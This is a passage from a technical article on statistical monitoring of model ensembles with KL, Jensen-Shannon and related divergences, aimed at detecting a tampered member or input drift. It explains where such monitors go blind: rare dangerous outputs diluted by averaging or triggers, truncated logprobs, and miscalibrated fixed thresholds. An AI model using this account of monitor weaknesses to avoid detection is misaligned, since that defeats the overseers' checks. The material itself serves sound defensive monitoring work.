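Truncation can also raise a tiny divergence to the maximum. Suppose one model gives four tokens the probabilities (0.26, 0.26, 0.24, 0.24) and another gives them (0.24, 0.24, 0.26, 0.26). Their JSD is about 0.001 bits. If each keeps only its top two tokens, they have none in common and the JSD is 1 bit. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) reports a similar effect in the Jensen-Shannon distance between models in the same ensemble. On full distributions, DNA models seemed to agree about as well as text models, because each DNA model gave roughly equal probability to every token. Under top-p truncation, the distance between DNA models rose,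 while the distance between text models barely changed. An operator should therefore compare models before truncation, or at least truncate them all in the same way and report the setting.

Interfaces to hosted models often return only the 5 to 20 highest logprobs at each position, so the operator may have to estimate the divergence from those alone. Kempf and colleagues, for example, approximated their KL divergences from the top 20. The lists usually cover most of the distribution. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that 16 tokens retained most of the probability on average. But when a token is on P's list and not on Q's, its probability under Q is unknown, except that it cannot exceed the smallest probability on Q's list or the total probability left off that list.

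Sampling whole answers also produces zeros. An output with a probability of 1% is missing from 82% of samples of twenty answers. The same problem affects the Population Stability Index, an industry score for drift in a model's inputs. The index adds the KL divergences in both directions, so it is undefined if either sample has an empty category. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* ran simulations comparing 1,000 random values with a second sample of 50, 100 or 1,000. The software's automatic choice of bins left so many empty that the index could be calculated in only 4 of 1,800 runs.

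### Different tokenisers

Models from different developers usually divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both answer "Paris" with probability 0.9 and "Lyon" with probability 0.1, but one has a single token for "Paris" while the other writes "Par" and then "is". The only token they share at the first position is "Lyon", so their JSD there is 0.9 bits, even though they give each answer with the same probability.

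The disagreement disappears if the comparison uses units that both members share. *Byte Language Models* (2026) proves that a source of complete texts has the same entropy under any two tokenisers that allow the original bytes to be recovered. In principle, one can therefore compare the members on complete texts or one byte at a time. In the example, both give the first byte of "Paris" a probability of 0.9.

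A model may be able to write the same bytes with several token sequences, so splitting tokens into bytes isn't enough to compute byte probabilities. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) describes an exact method that adds up the probabilities of all the token sequences covering the bytes. Converting byte probabilities into probabilities for another model's tokens is much harder, because it requires 30,000 to 250,000 probabilities at each position and any approximation errors in the byte probabilities compound.

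*Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) gives exact methods for converting between vocabularies built by byte-pair encoding, the most common way to build them. However, *TokSuite* (2025) reports that the public code for byte conversion relies heavily on one family of tokenisers and on spaces between words, so it would need extensive manual changes to handle Chinese and Farsi. These methods also need far more of the distribution than a list of twenty logprobs. For hosted models with different tokenisers, comparing sampled answers is often the only practical option.

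### Repairs and their biases

Some repairs remove the problem term. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, mentions that industry handles empty categories by setting the offending term to zero or by merging categories until none is empty. In the medicine example, setting the term for z to zero gives a KL divergence of −0.014 bits, which is impossible because KL is never negative. Merging z with an answer that Q gives half the time gives 0.00007 bits. Both repairs discard the one output that distinguishes the members. Ba recommends the JSD when small categories may be empty, because it needs no repair.

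*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) distinguishes two standard ways to handle truncated lists. The first rescales the listed probabilities to sum to one and ignores the rest. If the list omits z, this makes P and Q identical and their divergence zero. The second puts everything outside the list into a single extra category. If the list omits only z, this preserves the full JSD of 0.0050 bits, and KL(P ‖ Q) is still infinite.

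A bucket can also hide differences. Suppose P gives 0.01 to z and 0.005 to other unlisted tokens, while Q gives 0.015 to harmless unlisted tokens. Both buckets total 0.015, so the difference on z does not affect the score. Merging outputs cannot increase a KL divergence or a JSD, so a score with a bucket is a lower bound on the true one. This bound does not apply to the rate at which the divergence changes during training. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) notes that a single bucket can overestimate the omitted tokens' contribution to that rate, though the error is small if the listed tokens hold most of the probability.

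An operator who can run the models has a better option in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), which computes the terms for the top tokens exactly, then draws one of the remaining tokens at random and weights it to stand for all of them. The estimate is correct on average. But if most of the divergence comes from one rare token, most draws will miss it, so the operator needs many draws for a stable result.

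Another repair fills each gap in Q's list with the smallest probability that the interface returned. This is the largest value the missing token could have, so the repair tends to understate the divergence. The filled-in value also varies from prompt to prompt. If the last token on Q's list has a probability of one in a thousand, the KL divergence in the example is 0.020 bits. If Q is very confident and its last token has a probability of one in a hundred million, the divergence is 0.185 bits, so the same dangerous answer from P scores about nine times higher. If several tokens are missing, the filled-in values can also add up to more than the probability that remains.

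A skewed mixture compares P with a blend of the two members, aQ + (1 − a)P, where a is close to 1. The divergence is always finite because the blend contains a little of P. In the example it is 0.052 bits for a = 0.99 and 0.085 bits for a = 0.999. At a = 0.5 the blend is the mean distribution, and the result is P's member term, 0.0028 bits. The operator still has to choose the constant a, but its effect is easier to understand than that of a floor, because off-support mass contributes log[1/(1 − a)] per unit regardless of how much there is, and the total divergence can never exceed log[1/(1 − a)].

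Grouping answers by meaning avoids zeros that come only from differences in wording. *CoE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sampled answers from small open language models and grouped two answers together if each implied the other. When the models have equal weights, the paper's measure of disagreement over these groups is the JSD. The paper calls this measure KL and uses "Jensen-Shannon" for a symmetric comparison of each model with the mean.

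Sun and colleagues report that their KL version raised the accuracy of a two-model ensemble by 39.0% on 200 trivia questions, compared with 27.5% for their Jensen-Shannon version. This is weak evidence for preferring either divergence, because in their published algorithm the divergence only determines when the procedure stops. The comparison also concerns accuracy, not detection of an altered member.

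Grouping answers by meaning also introduces biases. The model that judges meaning may mistake a dangerous dose for a safe one and group z with harmless answers, or it may separate two phrasings of the same advice and create a false disagreement. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that differences in verbosity or formatting may still affect their score. They also sampled at most about ten answers per model, and a sample of ten misses an output with 1% probability about 90% of the time.

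### When the outputs no longer overlap

The JSD reaches its maximum of 1 bit when two distributions have no outputs in common, however similar or different those outputs are. Suppose one model always recommends 500 mg of a drug, another always recommends 501 mg and a third always recommends 5,000 mg. The JSD between the first and second is 1 bit, and so is the JSD between the first and third. The square root of the JSD has the same limitation.

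*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) presents the Wasserstein distance as a way to overcome the limitations of both divergences. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved between outputs to turn one distribution into the other. If the distance between outputs is their difference in milligrams, the second member is 1 away from the first, and the third is 4,500 away from the first.

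Most answers have no such natural scale, so someone has to choose how to measure the distance between them. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025), which uses the JSD to trace which documents influenced a language model's answer, discusses this difficulty. One option is edit distance, the number of letters one must add, remove or replace to turn one word into another. "Safe" is two edits from "unsafe" but at least four from "harmless", so edit distance places it closer to its opposite than to its synonym. Another option is the angle between embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent words. This angle reflects whatever that model learned, which may not include how dangerous it would be to confuse two words. The calculation also takes a lot of computation, since a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens needs a full table of 23 billion distances.

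A distance based on similarity doesn't solve the problem of rare outputs either. In the medicine example, the Wasserstein distance is e times the average distance from z to Q's answers, so an output with 1% probability at a distance of 1 contributes 0.01. It stands out only if the operator has already assigned dangerous answers a very large distance from the others, which requires knowing in advance what they look like. Maximum mean discrepancy, another similarity-based measure in the same work, is usually squared, which makes the contribution proportional to e squared.

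Measuring both divergence and distance avoids relying on one scale. *Quantifying the Reconstructability of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models* (2026) used the JSD to compare groups of model-generated proposals, because KL is undefined without overlap, and added cosine distance, which depends on the angle between vectors. If the JSD is high but the answers are close in meaning, they may differ only in wording. A large difference in meaning deserves more attention, though a small one does not prove safety.

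### Choosing between KL and the JSD

KL(P ‖ Q) is more sensitive than the JSD when P may have started to produce something that Q would not. If Q's probabilities are floored at one in a million, a dangerous answer that P gives 1% of the time scores 24 times as high under KL(P ‖ Q) as under the JSD. The reverse, KL(Q ‖ P), is only 0.0145 bits, so an operator with a reference model (a member trusted to be unchanged) should put the suspect model first and the reference second.

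This sensitivity is a drawback even when the operator has exact probabilities and needs no floor. Suppose an update lowers Q's probability for z from one in a million to one in ten billion. Q almost never produces z either way, yet KL(P ‖ Q) rises from 0.119 to 0.251 bits. Much of the variation in a KL score can therefore come from changes in Q that users will almost never see. Estimating such small probabilities from sampled answers would also take millions of samples or more.

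The JSD hardly changes under the same update, but this stability makes a rare, dangerous output easy to miss. If ordinary variation between members already produces a JSD of 0.01 bits, another 0.005 bits will not stand out. In an ensemble of ten in which only one member produces z, the JSD is 0.0033 bits. Averaging over many prompts reduces the JSD further if the behaviour depends on a rare trigger.

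Neither measure reflects how much an output matters. Kempf and colleagues compared two Gemini versions and found tables in 13.9% of the newer version's responses and 0.7% of the older version's. If we compare only whether a response contains a table, the KL divergence from the newer version to the older is 0.42 bits and the JSD is 0.056. This harmless formatting change scores higher on both measures than the 1% dangerous dose, even with the lower of the two floors.

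An operator can also report off-support mass directly, by choosing a cutoff such as one in ten thousand and adding up the probability that one member gives to outputs the other puts below it. In the example this is 0.01 whether Q's probability for z is zero, one in ten billion or one in a million. The cutoff is still arbitrary, but the exact choice matters only for outputs whose probability under the second member is close to it. The calculation also lists these low-probability outputs, so a person can check whether they are new table headings or dangerous doses.

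## How far identical copies of one model differ

Comparing copies of one model with the same weights shows the noise floor, which is the divergence that ordinary variation produces when nothing relevant has changed. Rounding can make the copies' probabilities differ slightly. Even when their probabilities are identical, the copies can seem to diverge if an operator has to estimate those probabilities from a limited number of sampled answers.

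### Rounding errors and batch size

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The company also added eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

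Text generation rarely uses operations that depend on which core of a graphics processor (GPU) finishes first, and repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues that the order does not change between runs of a language model because the cores finish at unpredictable times, although this is a common explanation.

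The main cause of these differences is batch size. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and its kernels (the routines that carry out each operation on the GPU) organise their sums according to the number of requests. When there are only a few, a kernel may split each sum among several cores to avoid leaving some idle, then combine the partial results. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see or control, so the same prompt can get slightly different probabilities at different times.

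Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a test in which one prompt was sent 1,000 times to a model running on vLLM, a program for serving language models. The temperature was zero, so the model always chose its most probable token. The standard kernels produced 80 distinct answers, and the batch-invariant kernels produced one.

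LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on the same kernels, for another serving program. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that these kernels slow down every request, including those that don't need identical results. Processing requests without batching would also work, but they say it severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle.

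At zero temperature, a tiny change in probabilities affects the output only when two tokens are almost tied. It then changes the chosen token and possibly everything after it. Eighty distinct answers can therefore occur even when the divergence is small, because the count reflects how often near-ties were resolved differently.

### Measured differences between configurations

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 questions and recorded the probabilities of all 152,064 tokens at the first position of each answer. They varied only the number format, the software, the method of computing attention and the batch size, keeping the weights and inputs the same. They reported Kullback-Leibler divergence, total variation and top-1 disagreement, but not Jensen-Shannon divergence.

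| Change | Mean KL (nats) | Mean total variation | Top-1 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention method, in FP32 | less than 0.000000001 | 0.000003 | 0% |
| FP32 to FP16 | 0.00001 | 0.0012 | 0.6% |
| FP32 to BF16 | 0.00080 | 0.0101 | 1.8% |
| Hugging Face to vLLM, in BF16 | 0.00109 | 0.0116 | 1.0% |
| Batch of 1 to batch of 50, in BF16 | 0.00095 | 0.0110 | 1.0% |
| BF16 to 8-bit weights | 0.0104 | 0.0365 | 3.6% |
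| Attention method, in BF16 | 0.0813 | 0.0718 | 8.0% |

FP32 uses 32 bits per number. FP16 and BF16 both use 16, but BF16 gives up precision for a wider range, so its rounding errors are about eight times larger. Compared with FP16, BF16 also has about eight times the total variation from FP32 and about 70 times the KL divergence. For small shifts, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift.

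For small differences, the JSD is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so the change in batch size corresponds to a JSD of about 0.0003 bits. That is well below the 0.005 bits produced by a dangerous answer that one member gives 1% of the time. But KL adds up over the tokens of an answer. If each of 500 tokens contributed as much as the first, the KL divergence between whole answers would be nearly half a nat. This is an extrapolation, because Wu and Xu measured only the first token of answers to short prompts.

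In BF16, one attention method rounds an intermediate table of numbers that the other keeps in higher precision. This produced a larger divergence than compressing the weights to 8 bits, and an operator comparing copies on different software could easily mistake it for tampering. Divergence can also be zero when the configuration stays the same. Wu and Xu repeated 25 prompts under each of their nine configurations, and every configuration reproduced its own results exactly.

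They also prove two limits that hold for any model at a temperature of 1. Let s be the difference between the largest and smallest change in the logits, the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. The KL divergence is at most s²/8 nats, and the top token cannot change if its logit exceeds the next highest by more than s. None of their 7,000 comparisons exceeded the KL limit.

Compared with FP32, the FP16 configurations and the BF16 configurations with the more precise attention method changed the top token only on near-ties. These were the 39 of the 500 prompts where the top token was less than 1.3 times as probable as the next one, and between 8% and 23% of their top tokens changed. A monitoring system with one threshold for every prompt will therefore give most of its false alarms on near-ties. Wu and Xu recommend separate checks for different groups of prompts.

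Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found a similar pattern in four models on three NVIDIA processors and one from Huawei. They varied the batch size from 2 to 16 and stopped each comparison when the runs first chose different tokens, so the preceding text was always the same. They measured the standard deviation and range of each token's probability rather than a divergence. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more than those close to 0 or 1. The variation was similar in all four models, which suggests that the floor depends more on how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1 than on the model.

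The effect of the number format also appears in longer tasks. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), models worked on mathematics and programming problems with different batch sizes. The average standard deviation of the top token's probability was between 0.002 and 0.005 in BF16, and between 0.0003 and 0.0008 in FP16. An operator who controls the servers can lower the floor by using a more precise format and keeping the software and batch size fixed, while users of a commercial endpoint have to measure it.

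### The divergence that sampling creates

When an operator sees only sampled answers, sampling error is usually much larger than rounding error. If two identical copies each answer a question 100 times, one might answer "yes" 52 times and the other 47 times. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between those frequencies is positive, although the true JSD is zero. Because the JSD is never negative, averaging over many questions does not cancel these errors.

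A standard statistical test shows how large this bias is. Suppose each of M members gives n answers, and each answer is one of k possible outputs. Let nᵢ(y) be the number of times member i gives output y, and let P̂ᵢ(y) = nᵢ(y)/n be its observed frequency. If every member may have its own distribution, the observed frequencies fit the data best, and the log-likelihood is

Σᵢ Σ nᵢ(y) log P̂ᵢ(y).

If all the members share one distribution, the best fit is the frequency of each output among all the answers. Since every member gives the same number of answers, this is the mean P̄ of the observed distributions, and the log-likelihood is

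Σᵢ Σ nᵢ(y) log P̄(y).

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives n Σᵢ KL(P̂ᵢ ‖ P̄), which is Mn times the JSD. The likelihood-ratio statistic, usually called G, is twice this difference:

G = 2Mn × JSD, with the JSD in nats.

Wilks's theorem states that if the members do share one distribution and n is large, G approximately follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of extra probabilities that separate distributions require, which is M(k − 1) − (k − 1) = (M − 1)(k − 1). The mean of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so identical members have an expected JSD of

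(M − 1)(k − 1) / (2Mn) nats.

For two identical copies with 100 answers each and 20 possible outputs, the G statistic is 400 times the JSD in nats and has 19 degrees of freedom. The expected JSD is therefore 19/400 = 0.0475 nats, or 0.069 bits. A chi-square variable with 19 degrees of freedom exceeds 30.14 in 5% of cases, so the 95% threshold for the JSD is 30.14/400 = 0.075 nats, or 0.109 bits.

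| Members | Answers from each | Possible outputs | Expected JSD (nats) | 95% threshold (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 0.0100 | 0.0237 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 0.0475 | 0.0754 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.0048 | 0.0075 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 0.0855 | 0.1013 |

Sampling ten times as many answers lowers both figures by a factor of ten, but adding members raises them. An ensemble of ten would therefore constantly exceed a threshold chosen for a pair. With 20 possible outputs, each member of a pair would need to give about 20,000 answers to one prompt to reduce the sampling bias to the level of the batch-size effect that Wu and Xu measured.

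Subtracting the expected value corrects the average but leaves the random variation, which has a standard deviation of 0.015 nats in the example. Averaging over prompts reduces this variation. With 100 prompts, identical members still have a mean JSD of about 0.0475 nats, but the 95% threshold falls to 0.050 nats. The operator can then detect a much smaller change, if the formula for the expected value is accurate.

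### When the approximation fails

The chi-square approximation needs enough answers in every category, and Ba cites the usual rule that each expected count should be at least 5. In Ba's simulations with five categories and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate was 5.1% with 500 observations in each sample and 5.8% with 100. With 100 answers and 20 possible outputs, every expected count reaches 5 only if all the outputs are equally likely, and language models rarely spread their answers that evenly.

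Suppose instead that the model gives one answer 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% evenly among the other 19. Most of the rare answers appear in neither sample, so the expected JSD is about 0.007 nats. A threshold of 0.075 would almost never give a false alarm, but it would miss many real changes.

The approximation can also cause too many false alarms. If 100 answers are spread evenly over 50 outputs, the expected count is 2 per output, and the nominal 5% threshold gives a false alarm about a quarter of the time. Even in the example with 20 equally likely outputs, a more exact calculation gives an expected JSD of about 0.051 nats instead of 0.0475. The difference hardly matters for one prompt, but 0.051 is above the 0.050 threshold for the average of 100 prompts, so an operator using the approximation there would get a false alarm more than half the time.

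A permutation test avoids the approximation. The operator pools the 200 answers to a prompt, randomly assigns 100 to each member, and recomputes the JSD. Doing this 9,999 times shows what values to expect if the members are identical. The test rejects that hypothesis if the observed JSD is among the highest 5% of all 10,000 values, counting the observed one. The false-alarm rate is at most 5% for any number and distribution of answers.

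With several prompts, the operator should shuffle the labels within each prompt and then average the JSDs. Mixing answers to different questions would make the shuffled samples differ for reasons unrelated to the members. The test also requires independent answers. If a server returns a stored answer to repeated requests, 100 answers may contain as little information as one.

### Fixed cut-offs

Many monitoring systems use the same threshold regardless of sample size. A common rule for the Population Stability Index treats a value below 0.10 as little change and 0.25 or more as significant change that requires action. Ba argues that these cut-offs have no theoretical basis because the error rates depend on the number of categories and observations. Ba's paper concerns the categories of a system's inputs, but the calculation is the same for the outputs of two members.

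For ten categories, the 95% threshold is 0.338 with 100 observations in each sample and 0.034 with 1,000. The cut-off of 0.10 is far too low for samples of 100 and too high for samples of 1,000. With 100 observations in each sample, the chi-square approximation implies that the divergence between samples from identical sources would exceed 0.10 about 83% of the time and 0.25 about 19% of the time.

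Large samples cause the opposite problem. In one of Ba's examples, a banking chatbot receives 5,000 requests in each of two weeks, and the share about account balances rises from 25% to 33%. The index is only 0.036, which counts as little change under the rule. But the test statistic is about 90, against a 95% threshold of 9.5, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The equivalent JSD is 0.0045 nats, against a threshold of about 0.0005.

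But a change can be statistically certain and still too small to matter. Ba accepts this and recommends reporting the size of the change along with the test result. However, Ba's scale for judging size is another rule of thumb. Changes below 0.01 nats count as negligible and those from 0.01 to 0.05 as small, whichever divergence is used. The chatbot's change is therefore small by its KL divergence of 0.018 nats but negligible by its JSD. A fixed minimum can still be useful alongside a calibrated test if the operator chooses it for one divergence and knows what change in behaviour it represents.

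Ba multiplies the JSD by 8n, which is correct when the reference distribution is known exactly. If the reference is another sample of n answers, it has its own sampling error, and the correct factor is 4n. In the 20-output example, using 8n with a sampled reference would give a false alarm about 72% of the time.

### Testing every hour

A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for a single test but not for one repeated every hour. Ba calculates that 52 weekly tests at that rate have a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm. An operator who tests every hour for 90 days runs 2,160 tests and should expect 108 false alarms. If every test uses the same stored reference sample, the alarms tend to come in runs, because an unrepresentative reference affects every comparison.

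The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the planned tests. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of about 0.002%, and the threshold in the 20-output example rises from 0.075 to about 0.14 nats. At this threshold, an altered member with a true JSD of 0.0175 nats (0.025 bits) would go undetected for about three weeks on average, because the hourly estimates would average 0.065 nats and exceed 0.14 only about once in 500 hours.

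Sequential tests are designed for repeated checks. Ba names three kinds but does not develop them. In alpha-spending, the operator divides the total false-alarm probability unequally among the tests, for example by giving test t a share of 0.05/(t(t + 1)). These shares never add up to more than 5%, so monitoring needs no end date, but the later thresholds become very strict.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) combines evidence from many hours. Each hour, the operator updates a running total S:

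S ← max(0, S + JSD − a).

The allowance a is slightly above the expected JSD of identical members, so S normally stays near zero. With a = 0.055, the altered member adds an average of 0.01 nats an hour to S. If the alarm goes off at S = 0.12, the operator learns of the change after about 12 hours instead of three weeks. A higher alarm level gives fewer false alarms but slower detection, and simulation can show the average time between false alarms. The exponentially weighted moving average, the remaining method on Ba's list, also combines recent results, with the most weight on the latest.

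Some tests keep their false-alarm guarantee however long they run. They work like a series of bets. A coin toss decides which of two members answers each query, and a program that sees only the answer bets on which member produced it. If the members are identical, the answer doesn't help the program guess, so the bets are fair. A program that starts with one unit of money then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the operator can set the alarm at 20 and check after every answer.

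If the members differ, the program can win. With the best possible bets, the logarithm of its money grows on average by the JSD, in nats, per answer, because the JSD is the information an answer gives about which member produced it. Reaching 20 units requires growth of log 20, or about 3 nats, which takes roughly 170 answers at a JSD of 0.0175 nats. In practice it takes longer, because the program must first learn which answers distinguish the members. The program may also have lost most of its money before a change occurs. A CUSUM avoids this problem because S never falls below zero, but it will eventually raise false alarms if monitoring continues long enough.

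Permutation and betting tests check whether the members have exactly the same distribution, but rounding can make the distributions of healthy copies differ. At a JSD of 0.00024 nats, about the size of the batch-size effect, an ideal betting test would raise an alarm after about 12,500 answers. An operator who monitors for months should therefore run two unaltered copies with the same prompts and number of answers, under the usual range of server loads, and set the CUSUM's allowance from their scores.

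## Classifiers facing changed inputs

Identical copies give the same answer to an unfamiliar input, so comparing them cannot show that the input is unfamiliar. An operator who wants to detect drift needs ensemble members with different weights. Operators usually get them by training one network design several times on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples each time.

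### Why members trained alike may split

Training pushes all members of an ensemble towards the same answers on the training data and similar inputs, but it does not directly constrain their answers elsewhere. Chance differences in training can therefore leave each member with a slightly different rule. Suppose five networks learn to recognise malignant tissue from one laboratory's slides. They may agree on every new slide from that laboratory but split three to two on slides from another that uses a stronger stain, because each network relies on a different mixture of colour and shape.

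Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, found that different random initialisations often produce similar classifiers, which then agree even on unfamiliar inputs. Too much variety is also a problem, because the classifiers then disagree on ordinary inputs and cause false alarms.

Their remedy is to create the disagreement deliberately. They take an unlabelled batch that mixes familiar and novel images and fine-tune each member to give the whole batch a single label, different for each member. The members learn the false label much more slowly for the familiar images than for the novel ones, because it contradicts the original training data. Stopping early therefore leaves members that disagree mainly on the novel images.

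In one test, the familiar images came from five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and the novel images came from the other five. An ordinary ensemble detected the novel images with an AUC of 0.80, and the deliberately diverse one reached 0.89. The AUC is the probability that a random novel image scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Țifrea and colleagues measured disagreement by total variation, averaged over pairs of ensemble members. Their method needs a batch that already contains a number of novel images, and it fine-tunes the members for each batch, so it suits a weekly check better than an immediate alarm.

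### When disagreement tracks error

An operator usually cares more about whether the answers have become worse than about whether the inputs have changed. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a finding by Jiang and colleagues that if two networks of the same design train on the same data and differ only in their randomness, the share of ordinary test inputs on which they agree is approximately equal to their accuracy.

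The result depends on calibration. If 90% of possible training runs would call a slide benign and 10% would call it malignant, two runs agree on it with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The runs are calibrated if 90% of all such slides really are benign, and a single run is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, which is also 0.82. More generally, if a share q(k) of the runs choose class k on each input in a group, and class k is correct for the same share of those inputs, then agreement and accuracy both equal Σ q(k)².

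Drift can break this equality between accuracy and agreement by changing only the accuracy. If only 60% of the slides in the group are benign after the change, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, but the runs still agree 82% of the time. In the extreme case, all the runs make the same errors and agree completely.

Calibration often fails on changed inputs, but agreement can still show which models are better. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that calibration failed on both artistic versions of familiar objects and microscope images of cells. Ranking models by agreement still nearly matched ranking them by true performance, with rank correlations of 0.926 for the artistic images and 0.979 for the cells, even though calibration was much worse for the cells.

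*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that classify blood cells. Each model's average agreement with the others correlated at 0.88 with its true score on the new images, while its accuracy on the original images correlated at 0.27 with that score. These tests used balanced samples of the cell types, and the paper warns that the method may not be robust to the uneven mixtures seen in clinics. An operator can also use a good ranking only to choose between the models, not to judge whether any of them is still accurate enough to use.

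### Agreement on the line

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) estimate the error rate itself without assuming calibration. They take many networks and plot each pair's agreement on ordinary inputs against its agreement on the changed inputs, which requires no labels for the changed inputs. They first apply the probit transform, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which spreads out values near 0 and 1. If the points fall on a straight line, that line usually has almost the same slope and intercept as the line relating the models' accuracies on the two sets. An operator can therefore fit the line using agreement, then use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the changed inputs from its known accuracy on ordinary ones.

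For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. An accuracy of 95% on clear photographs has a probit value of 1.645, which the line maps to 1.192, or 88.3% accuracy in fog. The line fitted to the models' true accuracies gives 87.4%.

For six of the eight changes in Baek and colleagues' main results, agreement and accuracy each followed a nearly straight line, and the estimates of error were off by 2% or less on average where this relation held. The exceptions were Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from different hospitals, and iWildCam, a set of photographs from wildlife cameras, where both agreement and accuracy were scattered around their lines. An operator can measure the scatter in agreement without any labels, and so can tell when the estimate is unreliable.

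However, the estimate can be wrong even when agreement follows a straight line. On CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of photographs resembling CIFAR-10, agreement fitted a line almost perfectly, but that line was steeper than the accuracy line. For a model with 95% accuracy on the original photographs, the agreement line gives 87.6% on the new ones and the accuracy line gives 83.6%. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) shows mathematically that the lines for disagreement and error can have different intercepts even when their slopes are equal. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) gives SearchQA, a set of questions, as another case where accuracy does not follow a line.

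Baek and colleagues also tested random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods. These models' accuracies fell on the same line as those of neural networks, but only the neural networks had a matching agreement line.

### Comparing KL, the JSD and top-1 disagreement

The agreement line uses only each model's top predicted class. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) tested whether using the full output distributions would improve it. The models are small by current standards, but the study compares the measures on the same models and images.

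They took 19 image classifiers, which form 171 pairs, and two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred. The changed inputs were versions of these photographs with 18 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and altered brightness, at five levels of severity. They compared top-1 disagreement, the JSD, the average of the KL divergences in both directions, and the Hellinger distance:

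H(P, Q) = √[½ Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))²].

Like the JSD, the Hellinger distance is symmetric and bounded. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outputs in common.

The first task was to estimate error from the line. To make error comparable with disagreement, Schirmer and colleagues defined a separate error for each measure, as the disagreement between a model and a distribution that puts all its probability on the correct class. For KL they used only one direction, which gives the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The four errors treat the same prediction very differently:

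| Probability given to the correct class | Top-1 error | Hellinger error | JSD error (nats) | KL error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.227 | 0.036 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.949 | 0.665 | 4.605 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.693 | 9.210 |

Schirmer and colleagues reported detailed results only for the 22 corrupted sets on which all four measures produced a nearly straight line. Half of these had the mildest level of corruption and none had the most severe. Hellinger distance gave the smallest percentage error on 17 of the 22, including all ten from CIFAR-10, and top-1 disagreement gave the smallest on the other five. The JSD was never best, though it had a smaller error than top-1 disagreement on 15. On mild CIFAR-10 fog, for example, the percentage errors were 0.70 for Hellinger, 0.82 for the JSD, 1.40 for KL and 2.26 for top-1.

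The order changed when they included every CIFAR-10 corruption, whether or not the points formed a line. Top-1 disagreement then had the lowest median percentage error, at 8.05, compared with 10.15 for Hellinger, 16.61 for the JSD and 19.62 for KL. This result is more relevant to an operator, who cannot limit drift to mild, well-behaved forms.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because each measure estimates a different kind of error. An operator cannot work out what share of the answers is wrong from an estimate of log loss, even one that is only 1% off. Finding that share requires top-1 disagreement or a way to convert the other errors into it.

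The ranking also depends on what the models are compared with. In a second experiment, Schirmer and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a much larger model trained on images and text, on the ordinary photographs and compared each classifier with it. This resembles using a reference model. In the published table, the JSD gave the smallest error on eight of the 17 corrupted sets with straight lines, top-1 disagreement on six and Hellinger on two. In the accompanying text, the counts for the JSD and top-1 disagreement are seven each.

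### Why KL can detect best and estimate worst

The second task was to tell corrupted photographs from clean ones, one photograph at a time. Schirmer and colleagues included two scores that need only a single model: its confidence, which is the probability of its top class, and its largest logit. The results are AUCs on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Score | CIFAR-10, most severe | CIFAR-100, mildest | CIFAR-100, most severe |
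|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 disagreement | 79.47 | 60.24 | 77.22 |
| Single-model confidence | 82.89 | 60.74 | 77.50 |
| Single-model largest logit | 82.60 | 61.09 | 78.15 |
| Hellinger distance | 83.52 | 61.49 | 79.59 |
| JSD | 83.26 | 61.45 | 79.73 |
| KL, both directions averaged | 83.34 | 61.80 | 80.10 |

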